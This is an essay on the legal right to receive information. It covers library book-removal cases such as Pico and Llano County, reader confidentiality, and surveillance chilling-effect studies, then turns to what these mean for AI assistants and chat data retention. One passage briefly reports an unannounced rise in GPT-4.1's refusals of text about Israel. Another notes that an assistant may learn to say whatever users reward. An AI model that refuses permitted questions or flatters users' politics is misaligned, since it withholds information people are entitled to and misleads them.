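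In Board of Education v. Pico (1982), a case about removing books from school libraries, Justice William Brennan wrote for three justices that students have a right to receive ideas. He said a school board violates that right if its decisive reason for removing a book is to deny students ideas it disagrees with. A board may still remove a book for being pervasively vulgar or educationally unsuitable, and Brennan's opinion didn't cover decisions about which books to buy. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that a board can't suppress ideas for political reasons but didn't think a school has a duty to supply them. Justice Byron White wanted a trial to establish the board's motives before the Court wrote what he called a "dissertation" on the First Amendment.

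A plurality opinion is one that wins more support than any other on the winning side, but not a majority of the Court. Lower courts don't have to follow it as they would a majority opinion. Under a 1977 rule, they look for the narrowest ground on which the winning justices agreed. In *Pico* the narrowest opinion was Justice White's, and he declined to say which motives would be unconstitutional. The school board put the books back that year, so no trial determined its motives.

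Duncan counts five justices in *Pico* (Blackmun and the four dissenters) who rejected the idea that a school must provide particular information. Judge Stephen Higginson, who wrote the dissent in the Llano case, counts seven who accepted that officials can't choose library books "in a narrowly partisan or political manner". Both counts are right, because a justice could hold both views. But three of Higginson's seven were dissenters who would have ruled for the school board, and judges usually can't base a binding rule on dissents.

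The seven justices agreed that it would be unconstitutional for a Democratic school board to remove every book written by or in favour of Republicans. Brennan gave the example, and Justice William Rehnquist "cheerfully" conceded the point in his dissent.

### A disruptive visitor and an internet filter

*Kreimer v. Morristown* (1992) concerned access to a public library building. Richard Kreimer, a homeless man, often visited the library in Morristown, New Jersey. Staff said he stared at and followed other visitors, and that his smell kept people out of parts of the library. The library adopted rules that let staff remove people who disturbed others, weren't using the library for its purposes, or had offensive hygiene.

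A three-judge panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states, upheld the rules. It also held that the right to receive information includes "some level of access to a public library", the strongest statement any appeals court had made about readers' rights in libraries. Although Kreimer lost, the decision gave later library users a precedent. Duncan replies that the panel was deciding when a library can evict people, which has no bearing on when it can remove books.

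In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), librarians challenged a law that gave libraries federal money for internet access only if they installed filters against obscene and other illegal images. Filters also block much lawful material by mistake. The Court upheld the law six to three, again without a majority opinion. Rehnquist, by then chief justice, wrote for four justices that libraries have always had to choose what is worth offering, and that a library doesn't provide internet terminals to create a public forum "any more than it collects books" for that purpose.

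Justices Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer cast the other two votes, and both relied on the fact that an adult could ask a librarian to turn the filter off. The government's lawyer had assured the Court that the adult wouldn't have to explain why. Kennedy thought a particular library might still face a challenge if its staff couldn't or wouldn't unblock lawful sites promptly.

This fits awkwardly with *Lamont*, the 1965 case in which the Court refused to let the Post Office make people ask for a magazine. In 2003 it let libraries make people ask for a website. Rehnquist answered that nobody has a constitutional right to get information at a library "without any risk of embarrassment". It matters legally that the library was paying for the internet connection while the Post Office was only holding somebody else's mail, but a shy person who wants to read about a banned party would probably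 feel much the same about both requests.

### Seventeen books in Llano County

Llano County, Texas, has about 21,000 people and three library branches. In 2021 some residents began a campaign against children's books with titles such as *I Broke My Butt!*, and two residents kept borrowing the books so that nobody else could. The campaign spread to books about race and sex on a state legislator's list. A resident emailed the county judge, who heads the county government, that the libraries contained "pornographic filth".

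The library director removed 17 books. Two of them, Isabel Wilkerson's *Caste* and a history of the Ku Klux Klan for young readers, were about racism in American history. Barbara Baker, a librarian, refused to take books off the shelves because she considered it censorship, and the director later fired her for insubordination and other reasons. The county closed all three branches for three days to search for inappropriate books, then replaced the library's advisory board and gave several of the campaigners seats on the new one.

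Seven library users sued in 2022. The director testified that the books were removed through routine weeding, the regular removal of damaged, outdated or unused books. The head librarian of the Llano branch testified that most of the removals broke the county's own weeding rules, and the county's lawyers chose not to cross-examine her. The trial judge found that the real motive was probably to limit access to certain viewpoints, and ordered all 17 books returned. A divided three-judge appeals panel then cut the order to eight books.

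In May 2025 the full Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reheard the case and dismissed the free speech claims by ten votes to seven. The majority held that library users can't use the right to receive information to challenge a library's removal of a book. They gave four main reasons.

The right only limits interference. The government can't stop you from getting a book from somebody who wants to give it to you, but it doesn't have to buy you one. Duncan is right that the Supreme Court's cases from 1943 to 1976 all fit this description. The dissenters replied that the library users weren't demanding any particular book, only that the county stop removing books out of hostility to the ideas in them, which they considered a form of interference.

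**A right to challenge removals would also cover purchases.** Refusing to buy a book keeps it from readers as effectively as removing it. Higginson quotes an answer from Justice David Souter, who wrote that "we can smell a rat" when a library removes a book for reasons unrelated to wear, age or demand. A library doesn't buy millions of books, usually because it can't afford them, so a refusal to buy is weak evidence of motive. This is a good reason to expect more successful lawsuits about removals than about purchases, but it doesn't show that a politically motivated refusal to buy is acceptable. At the hearing, the library users' lawyers seemed to agree that it isn't.

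**Judges have no workable standard.** The two judges in the panel's majority had disagreed about nine of the 17 books. Duncan was also astonished that the users' lawyers said a library couldn't remove a former Klan leader's book for its view that Black people are inferior. He called advice in librarians' own manuals "unmistakably viewpoint discrimination". In its guide, the Texas state library tells staff to weed "biased or unbalanced and inflammatory items" about immigration, and an ALA handbook recommends removing items with stereotypes or outdated thinking.

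The manuals are embarrassing for the ALA, which had joined a brief saying that weeding isn't a way to remove controversial books. Librarians can reply that an old guide to immigration law misleads people whatever its politics, but calling a book "biased" or "inflammatory" requires judging its viewpoint. Higginson responds that a removal made for partisan reasons would be wrong even if a manual seemed to permit it. And even if librarians do make such judgements, county commissioners don't necessarily deserve the same freedom to make them, but the ten judges' rule doesn't distinguish between librarians and commissioners.

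Duncan suggests that people can get the books elsewhere by buying them, borrowing them from a friend or trying another library. Higginson points out that many people can't afford to buy every book they want. The dissenters in *Pico* also argued that the books were available elsewhere, but their alternatives included the public library, which had put all nine of the school board's banned books on display. The argument is weaker when the public library itself removes the books.

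### Is a library's collection the government's own message?

Duncan's second ground for dismissing the case was the government speech doctrine, which lets a government choose its own message without being neutral between viewpoints. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that a Utah city was speaking for itself when it accepted a Ten Commandments monument for a park and rejected another religion's monument. Duncan argued that a library does the same when it selects books, and that its message is "These books are worth reading."

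Duncan argues that a library's message lies in its selection of books, not in their words. This is a good answer to the usual objection that a library with thousands of contradictory books would be talking nonsense. A museum doesn't contradict itself by showing both Rembrandt and Warhol.

But "worth reading" doesn't describe well what librarians think they are doing. Forrest Spaulding kept *Mein Kampf* in Des Moines so that people could understand a danger, and Llano County's own policy said it didn't endorse any author's viewpoint. Duncan also suggests that anyone who doubts that libraries choose among ideas ask a librarian for the Holocaust denial section. Some research libraries could show them one, since denial literature has its own shelf numbers.

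Ten of the 17 judges rejected the users' claim, but only seven of them joined the part of the opinion on government speech. That part isn't a holding of the court, although it contains the words "we hold". Even The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, attributes the government-speech conclusion to the ten-judge majority.

The difference could matter in a later case brought by an author or publisher. The ten-judge holding is about people who want to receive books, and all the plaintiffs in Llano were readers. An author or publisher could still argue that the county had discriminated against their speech, but that argument would also fail if the seven judges' view became law. Higginson's view that the two grounds do not differ in practice is true for readers, but it may not hold for authors and publishers.

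The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on December 8, 2025. The users had asked whether the First Amendment applies when officials remove books to censor particular viewpoints, according to SCOTUSblog's *Little v. Llano County* (2025). The refusal leaves the ruling in force in three states, though it doesn't decide who was right. The American Library Association's *Supreme Court refuses to hear Little v. Llano County* (2025) predicts that this will "significantly restrict the freedom to read" there. Whether it does depends on local officials, since the ruling allows them to remove books but doesn't require it. During the hearing, the county's lawyer accepted that a library could remove every book about hunting without violating the free speech clause, and hoped that politics would discourage it.

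### Iowa and Arkansas

The Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from Arkansas to North Dakota, seemed for a while to oppose the Fifth Circuit's position, but their disagreement is now much smaller.

A 2023 Iowa law requires school libraries to remove any material that describes or shows a sex act. Publishers, authors, teachers and a student's mother challenged it in *Penguin Random House v. Robbins*. In August 2024, the Eighth Circuit ruled on that case and a related one together in *GLBT Youth in IA Schools v. Reynolds* (2024). It lifted a trial judge's order against the law and sent both cases back for a fuller analysis. It also rejected Iowa's argument that placing and removing school library books is government speech, because it doubted that the public would see it that way. The Authors Guild (2024), one of the plaintiffs, welcomed the rejection of that argument as a "crucial determination".

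The trial judge blocked the law again, and in April 2026 a three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit unanimously lifted that order too. In *Penguin Random House, LLC v. Robbins*, the panel agreed with the Fifth Circuit that *Pico* has no binding First Amendment holding, and found that the student was unlikely to win a claim based on a right to receive books. The panel described the 2024 ruling as having "expressed doubts" about government speech, which is weaker than the Authors Guild's description, and left the government speech question open.

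The panel considered the publishers and authors separately. It treated a school library as part of the curriculum, so a state may restrict the books if its reasons are "reasonably related to legitimate pedagogical concerns". The state usually wins under that test. But the test comes from a case about a school newspaper, and the panel's reasoning depends on the library belonging to a school, so it doesn't directly apply to a public library, where adults choose what to read.

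The plaintiffs had asked the court to block the library rules as a whole. After the court refused to rehear the case, the publishers filed a new, narrower complaint on July 27 about nine books, according to Penguin Random House. These include George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm*, and Richard Wright's *Native Son*. A judge may find it harder to explain how removing *Animal Farm* benefits students than to approve a general rule about sex.

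*Fayetteville Public Library v. Crawford County* concerns Arkansas's Act 372 of 2023, which applies to public libraries. Under the act, librarians and booksellers can be imprisoned for up to a year for knowingly making an item that is "harmful to minors" available to a minor. The act also requires libraries to adopt a procedure for challenging books. A trial judge struck down both provisions, but the Eighth Circuit reversed that decision on July 30, 2026, in *Fayetteville Public Library v. Murray*, without relying on the government speech doctrine.

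The court held that nobody could challenge the procedure yet, because libraries hadn't adopted one and no reader had lost access to a book through it. The librarians and booksellers could challenge the criminal law, but they lost because they hadn't given the court enough evidence to compare the statute's lawful uses with its unlawful ones. Chief Judge Steven Colloton agreed with the result but doubted that libraries should have to itemise their whole catalogues to win such a case. He would have ruled against the challengers for the Fifth Circuit's reason, that readers have no constitutional right to "books of their choice at taxpayer expense". The other two judges didn't adopt that reason, so whether readers have such a right is still an open question for public libraries in the Eighth Circuit.

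In *Arkansas librarians grapple with enforcing book restriction law after court ruling*, Vrbin (2026) reported that the ruling hadn't formally taken effect by August 10 and that library directors still didn't know how officials would enforce the law. The ACLU of Arkansas, which represents some of the plaintiffs, was considering a further appeal.

Other courts may still disagree. The Fourth Circuit is considering a case about books that the Defense Department removed from its schools for military families, and the Authors Guild (2026) and two publishers filed a brief supporting the students in June. For now, library users have a much stronger claim when the government stops them from getting a book than when it decides not to lend them one.

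### What the cases mean for assistants

All these cases concern governments. A private company doesn't violate the First Amendment when its assistant refuses to explain a separatist party's programme, any more than a bookshop does when it declines to stock the party's newspaper. The person asking can't rely on *Lamont* or *Pico*, but may have other legal claims, for example if the company broke a contract or discriminated unlawfully.

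A public library's own chatbot is different because the library is part of the government. Even so, a Texas county could probably tell its chatbot not to recommend the 17 books. A reader who sued would have to persuade a judge that the Llano ruling applies to a library's book collection but not to its chatbot.

The right to receive information would matter more if a government tried to stop a company from answering. If Congress banned assistants from summarising the Chinese government's account of a war, someone who wanted the summary could cite *Lamont* and might not have to show that an assistant has any right to speak. Lamont won as a reader, and the Court did not decide whether the *Peking Review*'s foreign publisher had First Amendment rights.

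The case would be difficult, though. In 2024 the Supreme Court said a listener needs "a concrete, specific connection to the speaker", and it isn't obvious who the speaker is when software composes the answer. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

### May a state order a company to be balanced?

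*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the closest the Supreme Court has come to this question. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large social media platforms from suppressing users' posts, because legislators believed the platforms were suppressing conservatives. Texas, for example, barred platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include the platforms' owners, challenged both laws.

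All nine justices agreed to send the cases back, because the lower courts had looked mainly at feeds like Facebook's and hadn't asked how the laws would apply to everything else, such as private messages. To guide those courts, Justice Elena Kagan wrote in the majority opinion that choosing which of other people's posts to include, and how to arrange them, is "expressive activity", as it is for a newspaper editor. A state therefore can't interfere just because it wants a better balance of views. Kagan wrote that the government has no business trying to "un-bias" private expression it considers biased.

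Five justices supported all of this. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two others, considered the remarks about particular feeds non-binding. Even so, a law requiring every assistant to give the two main parties equal space would be very hard to defend in court, because it would have the same purpose that Kagan rejected.

AI assistants may not always get the same protection as feeds. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion, wondered whether a company is still expressing itself if it leaves it to an AI system to determine what counts as hateful. The majority also did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' online behavior are protected. A company that writes detailed instructions on how its assistant should handle political questions, as OpenAI has in its Model Spec, can at least point to choices people made. A company whose assistant has simply learned to say whatever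 users reward would have a weaker argument.

*Moody* protects a company's freedom to be one-sided, but that doesn't mean a company should be. A newspaper may endorse a candidate every day, and its readers know that it has opinions.

### The order on "woke AI"

A government can also influence assistants by deciding which ones to buy. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy language models only if they follow two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which means models should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means models should be nonpartisan and shouldn't distort answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also shouldn't deliberately build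 in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Much of this resembles what librarians promise. The exception for users who ask would even cover a student who wants only one side's case. But the order gives only one example of a dogma, and it is one that the president's opponents tend to support. A librarian who wrote a rule against bias and used only the other party's beliefs as examples would have trouble convincing anyone that the rule was neutral.

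In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Agencies must get certain documents from sellers, including a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and must have a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or the hidden instructions a model receives. The guidance relies mostly on disclosure and contract terms, which are easier to check than neutrality.

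The order is on firmer legal ground than the Texas law because the government is a customer. It has wide freedom to decide what its own staff use, much as the 2003 plurality let Congress attach conditions to library funding. But in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't require groups it funded to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition controlled what they said outside the programme. By the same reasoning, an agency can probably insist on a neutral model for its own employees, but a demand that the company change the assistant it sells to everyone else would be much easier to challenge. Even without such a demand, a rule for federal offices could affect what the public gets, because a company may not want to maintain two versions.

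### Access to information in European human rights law

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights explicitly protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority", so European judges didn't have to derive a right to receive information from the right to speak. States may restrict this freedom by law when necessary in a democratic society, for example to prevent crime or protect other people's reputations.

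The European Court of Human Rights has gone a little further than American courts in making governments supply information. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), it ruled by 15 votes to two that Hungarian police should have given a human rights group information about lawyers they had appointed for suspects. The court considers why the applicant wants the information, whether it is of public interest, whether the applicant acts as a public watchdog, and whether the information already exists, so this isn't a general right to government files. A journalist therefore has a better claim than someone who is merely curious, though a reference librarian should help both equally. The Convention binds states, so it doesn't directly entitle anybody to an answer from a private assistant either.

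### Advice a company could take from the cases

No US court in these cases required a private company to answer a question, cover every viewpoint or explain a refusal. A company can still learn from the judges' reasoning, including some dissents, but would be choosing to follow it as ethical advice.

*Lamont* is a warning that even conditions that look minor can deter people from seeking information. A company might let its assistant discuss extremist or foreign propaganda only after the user confirms that they want it and gives a reason. Someone who thinks the company keeps a record might decide not to ask, just as some people would have left the Post Office's card unanswered. A strong safety reason may justify the condition even if it deters some users, but discomfort with the politics doesn't.

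Brennan's test in *Pico* works better as a question for staff than it did as law. If a company's policy team wants the assistant to stop discussing a party's manifesto, the team can ask whether it would make the same decision about an equally risky manifesto from a party it supports. Judges struggle to establish other people's motives from emails and testimony, but the team has better access to its own. Its members can still deceive themselves about their motives.

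Souter's suspicion of removals also applies to AI companies. The unannounced rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel may have had an innocent technical cause. But a company that withdraws help on a political subject should expect people to suspect a political motive, and publishing the reason would let them judge for themselves.

Companies can fairly make Duncan's argument that people can look elsewhere, since someone who dislikes one assistant can usually open another or go to a library. But that argument works only if people know they need to look. A reader in Llano who can't find *Caste* in the catalogue knows what to order from a bookshop. If an assistant answers a question about American racism and leaves out, without saying so, the historians its maker dislikes, the person asking has no title to look for.

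## Keeping inquiries confidential

When the Supreme Court sided with Corliss Lamont in 1965, it assumed that fewer people would ask for communist magazines if they had to return a card to get them. Librarians likewise assume that a patron who thinks others will find out what they asked may avoid any subject that could embarrass them or get them into trouble, even if reading about it is legal. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

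In the journal issue that Hauptman edited, Rhoda Garoogian describes a woman who phoned a Brooklyn library in 1988 because she needed an index to find newspaper reports on a Soviet Communist Party congress. The woman asked whether the librarian would report her to the FBI if she came in to use it. The librarian said no, but the woman still didn't want to send anyone to the library. Most people with the same fear wouldn't phone to mention it, so a library can't easily count how many questions go unasked because of it.

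### Do watched readers avoid controversial subjects?

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia. He took a list of terrorism-related terms that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media and found 48 matching articles, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, totaling about 81 million.

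Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards. But traffic might have been falling anyway, so Penney also fitted a model that separates a sudden drop from a gradual trend:

*views* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *month* + *b*₂ × *after* + *b*₃ × *months since June 2013*

Here *b*₀ is the starting level and *b*₁ is the monthly trend before the disclosures. The variable *after* is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so *b*₂ measures the sudden change and *b*₃ any change in the trend. Penney also controlled for total traffic to English Wikipedia.

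The model showed an immediate drop of 853,586 views, almost 30% of the total for May 2013. Much of the drop depended on one article, "Hamas". Its views rose from about 72,000 in a typical month to more than 900,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting. Without that article, the drop was just under 20%, and views went from rising by about 30,000 a month to falling by about 33,000 a month.

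Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney treats this as a sign of a chilling effect, but the average is below the midpoint, so on average people leaned slightly towards reading the articles anyway.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's careful statistics but notes that he counted only desktop views of the articles, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain part of the later decline, though probably not a sudden drop in one month.

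A more damaging critique came from a statistician working for the US government, which Wikipedia's parent organisation was suing over the surveillance. *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) found that traffic to the 48 articles peaked in April 2013 and was already falling in May, before the disclosures. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may have sent people to articles on terrorism, and their interest would have faded without Snowden. Salzberg also found no long-term decline in traffic through 2018, and argued that combining the articles' traffic hid large differences between them.

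Salzberg was a paid expert for one side and offered no alternative model, but anyone can check the date of the peak. Penney's figures probably overstate the effect. An earlier MIT study, also described in The Signpost, found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell 5% after the disclosures, and an effect of that size seems more believable.

Experiments can avoid the problem of other events happening at the same time. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt included a news article on a sensitive topic, in one of two randomly assigned versions, only one of which mentioned data surveillance. For example, one article was about abortion bans in US states, and the version that mentioned surveillance was about women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans. The participants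 then said whether they felt comfortable searching for information on the topic and, if so, pasted in a link they had found.

The surveillance version reduced the odds that a participant would search by 13%. That would lower a 60% chance of searching to about 57%. The effect is small, but so was the reminder. Participants who happened to get more of the surveillance articles over the six weeks were also less comfortable searching, but weren't clearly less willing to share opinions or personal information.

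Festic and colleagues list earlier studies with mixed results. In Hong Kong, opponents of the government feared the 2020 national security law more than other people did, but their fear was associated with tighter privacy settings and more political activity on Facebook.

An average can also hide a strong effect on the people with the most to fear. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, a later survey, Penney asked people how they would react to four hypothetical situations. In *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (Slate, 2017), Penney concludes that surveillance affects some groups more than others, and that women and younger people were less likely to take steps to protect themselves. The Swiss experiment found that women were less comfortable searching in general, but it found no consistent evidence that the reminders affected them more.

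The evidence supports the librarians' assumption, though less strongly than the Wikipedia study suggested. Most people will probably still look up a war even if they think someone is watching, but an exile looking up the opposition in their home country has much more reason to stop.

### Government agents and library records

In 1970 US Treasury agents asked several libraries for the names of people who had been borrowing books about explosives. Milwaukee's library complied after the city attorney ruled that the records were public, while Atlanta's refused to comply without a subpoena. The ALA adopted a confidentiality policy that year in response to the agents' requests.

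The FBI later ran what it called the Library Awareness Program. In 1987 its agents visited a science library at Columbia University and asked a clerk about foreigners who used it. It then came out that agents had been visiting libraries across the country to ask what particular patrons were reading. The FBI said Soviet spies were using libraries to collect sensitive information. That may have been true, but a Russian physicist reading physics journals would have looked the same as a spy reading them.

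Local officials could be just as indiscriminate. A sheriff's deputy asked one library director, whom Garoogian interviewed, for a year of records on everyone who had borrowed books about satanism. The deputy was acting on a theory that satanists tend to use drugs, not investigating a crime. The district attorney's office withdrew the subpoena for the records once senior staff looked at it. After a newspaper reported the story, some patrons wanted to hand in their library cards, and a mother used her own card to borrow a book on witchcraft so that it wouldn't appear on her son's.

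State laws now give librarians a basis for refusing such requests. Thirty-nine states had laws on the confidentiality of library records when Garoogian wrote in 1991, and Holt counted 49 with some protection in 2003. Most require a court order or subpoena before a library hands over a record, but some cover only certain types of library or only borrowing records. Congress passed a bill protecting video rental records in 1988, but dropped the part covering library records because members couldn't agree on how it would affect the police.

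The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11, 2001, attacks, made it easier for the FBI to get records from libraries and businesses. It also expanded the use of national security letters, which the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. The government had some reason to be interested in libraries, since some of the hijackers had used library computers to send email.

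In 2005 the FBI sent a national security letter to Library Connection, which ran a computer network for more than two dozen Connecticut libraries. The FBI wanted to know who had used a particular internet address during 45 minutes one afternoon that February. The letter also barred the recipients from telling anyone about it. The organisation's director, George Christian, and three board members refused to comply and sued as "John Doe" in *Doe v. Gonzales*.

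That September, Judge Janet Hall ruled that banning the four librarians from identifying themselves probably violated the First Amendment. The ban stayed in force during the government's appeal, so they couldn't tell Congress about their experience while it debated renewing the Patriot Act. The government stopped defending the ban in April 2006, a few weeks after Congress renewed the act, and soon withdrew its demand for the records.

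The librarians protected their patrons, but no court decided whether the FBI could demand library records in this way. The FBI's request was also far narrower than the deputy's, and a judge might well have approved it if the FBI had shown evidence of a threat sent from that address. The best reason to object was that no judge had reviewed the request.

### The Tattered Cover test

The Tattered Cover, a Denver bookshop, won a clearer ruling from the Colorado Supreme Court in *Tattered Cover, Inc. v. City of Thornton* (2002). Police had found a methamphetamine laboratory in the bedroom of a trailer home, along with two new books on how to make drugs. In the rubbish they found an empty envelope from the shop, addressed to one of the suspects, and they wanted the shop to tell them what had been in it.

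The police first asked for every order the suspect had ever placed, then for a month of purchases, and finally for the one order. Joyce Meskis, the shop's owner, refused each time. She testified that more than a hundred customers had written to support her, and that people would be less willing to buy controversial books if the police could find out what they bought.

The Colorado Supreme Court held that people have a right to buy books anonymously. Before police can search an innocent bookseller's customer records, the bookseller must have a chance to oppose the search at a hearing. The police must show a need for the specific record that is compelling enough to outweigh the harm to readers. The judge can consider whether the police have other reasonable ways to get the evidence, whether the warrant is too broad, and whether the police want the record because of what the books say.

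The police lost on this test. They had found fingerprints on the laboratory glassware, but nine months later there was no record that they had compared them with the suspect's. They could also have found out who slept in the bedroom by asking the neighbours. Their main theory was that whoever bought the books must have run the laboratory, but the court pointed out that the suspect might have bought them out of curiosity or for a friend. The envelope turned out to have contained a book on Japanese writing.

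The ruling rests on Colorado's constitution, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. It also doesn't protect reading records in every case. If the police had no fingerprints or witnesses and needed the record of one purchase to solve a murder, they might win under the same test.

### Keeping few records, and when to speak

A library can't hand over a record it doesn't have. Bunge passes on advice to limit how much a record identifies the client, how long the library keeps the record and who can see it. Many library systems now delete the link between a borrower and a book once the book is returned. After the Patriot Act, the public libraries in Santa Cruz, California, began shredding records every day.

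Deleting borrowing records protects readers even when the law doesn't or a librarian gives in to pressure. But the library then can't remind people of a title they borrowed or recommend something similar. John Swan also worried that too much secrecy would discourage people from talking openly about books in one of the few places where they still do.

People also tell librarians things that no deletion policy covers. Bunge would let a librarian reveal confidential information only after very careful thought, and only if highly certain that silence would have serious consequences, or when a competent legal authority requires it. These conditions are narrow because the client has trusted the librarian, and because other clients will trust librarians less if they hear of a disclosure. A bad feeling about what someone reads is not nearly enough to justify one, especially since innocent readers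 vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

Garoogian even argues that it is better for a crime to go unpunished than for a librarian to reveal a patron's reading habits. One of her own examples suggests otherwise. A Seattle woman on trial for killing her husband with cyanide in a headache medicine had borrowed library books that discussed the poison. She said she borrowed them because she was worried about toxic plants near the children she looked after. A jury convicted her of killing her husband and a stranger who had bought another poisoned bottle. Her reading alone wouldn't have proved her guilt, but the court had good reason to hear about it alongside the other evidence.

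In another of Garoogian's cases, a returned book fell open on a library floor, and inside was a detailed plan to assassinate the president, including the date. The director called the Secret Service but wouldn't name the borrower. Agents pressed her for five days and questioned her patriotism, but she complied only when they produced a subpoena.

She was right to report the plan. Withholding the last borrower's name is harder to defend, because a specific target and date seem to meet Bunge's conditions, and an assassin could have acted during those five days. But she had told the authorities enough to get a subpoena the same day, and the borrower might not have written the note.

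### What AI companies keep

A conversation with an assistant reveals much more than a library record does. The Tattered Cover's invoice could show what somebody bought, but a chat may also include why they wanted it, what they already believed and what they were afraid of. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that chatbots encourage people to reveal more by asking follow-up questions. The same kind of question makes a reference interview useful. Many participants, particularly in states that restrict abortion, worried about surveillance and often avoided discussing the subject with a chatbot.

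Chatbot users have some reason to worry about privacy, since companies must comply with valid legal demands for users' data. In a US warrant made public in 2025, investigators asked OpenAI to identify a suspect from prompts the suspect had described to an undercover agent. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they didn't expect their chats to stay private. Telling them the data would help fight terrorism didn't significantly change whether they thought sharing it was acceptable.

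Deleting a chat may not keep it confidential. In 2025, OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of users deleting them. But that May, in a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence. The order covered most personal accounts, though not OpenAI's business and university services. The duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but in November the judge told OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

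The people who wrote those chats weren't parties to the lawsuit. The order is a good argument for the librarians' habit of keeping few records, because a judge can stop a company from deleting chats even if it promised to delete them.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep chats. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, unless the user turns this off. A student who returns to an essay on a civil war doesn't have to explain it again. But memory creates a long record of a user's political interests, which an assistant could use to tailor answers to their politics.

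**Reporting users to the police.** In August 2025, OpenAI said that human reviewers could refer a user to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the company disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier. It had considered telling the police but decided that the chats didn't meet its threshold. With a strict standard for disclosure, a company will sometimes not report a user who later attacks people.

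OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline, so readers can't tell whether the number is rising. The total also doesn't show how many referrals prevented violence and how many sent police to someone who had made a joke. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that the company plans a Community Safety Report for 2027. That report would be more useful if it included those outcomes.

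Anthropic also reports users to the police. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two referrals within six weeks, hers and that of a San Francisco user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either referral. A company could reasonably keep the details of its detection methods secret, but users should know roughly what would lead it to call the police.

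Bunge's conditions would allow some of these referrals, but he was writing about librarians who come across a danger in the course of their work. The director in Garoogian's story learned of the plot because a book fell open. A company that scans chats for threats is more like a librarian who opens every returned book to look for notes. Scanning will find more real plots, but also many more false alarms.

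### Judging intent requires records

An assistant that tries to judge why someone is asking has a reason to remember everything they have asked, because twenty questions about explosives over a month might reveal more than one would. But the company then has to keep a month of everyone's questions, including those asked for innocent reasons, and the police, a litigant or a hacker may later obtain them.

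Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, which requires the system to look back at those chats. ChatGPT will also give fewer details about the weapons and equipment used in past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Bot Mutiny relied only on OpenAI's own announcement, so how well either rule works isn't known.

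The second rule protects privacy better because the assistant doesn't need to know anything about the person. But it also restricts historians of terrorism, so a company should use such rules only for details that are dangerous no matter who has them, and have the assistant answer most other questions without consulting the user's history. The assistant will then miss a few dangers that only the history would have revealed.

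### A politician's schedule, over four weeks

Suppose someone asks an assistant when a government minister will next speak in parliament. A week later they ask which towns the minister is visiting this month, and the week after that, which visits are open to the public. In the fourth week they ask which door the minister uses at the town hall.

At a library, four different librarians might each answer one of these questions without knowing about the others. An assistant with memory could see all four, and together they look like preparation for an attack, but also for a protest, a newspaper profile or a constituent's visit to complain about a closed hospital.

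The assistant should answer the first three from published schedules, regardless of what it remembers. It can decline the fourth without remembering anything, because the location of a minister's private entrance would greatly help an attacker and few other people. It can offer the public entrance, the press office's number or the rules for protests outside instead. The same goes for the minister's home address or daily route, so most of the protection in this case doesn't depend on keeping a record.

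A record would matter if the asker had written in the second week, "I hope somebody shoots the minister." An assistant without memory wouldn't know about that remark when the asker later asked about the town hall. But people say such things in anger, and the remark describes no plan. The assistant can be more careful for the rest of that conversation, but the company shouldn't call the police or keep a file on the asker because of it.

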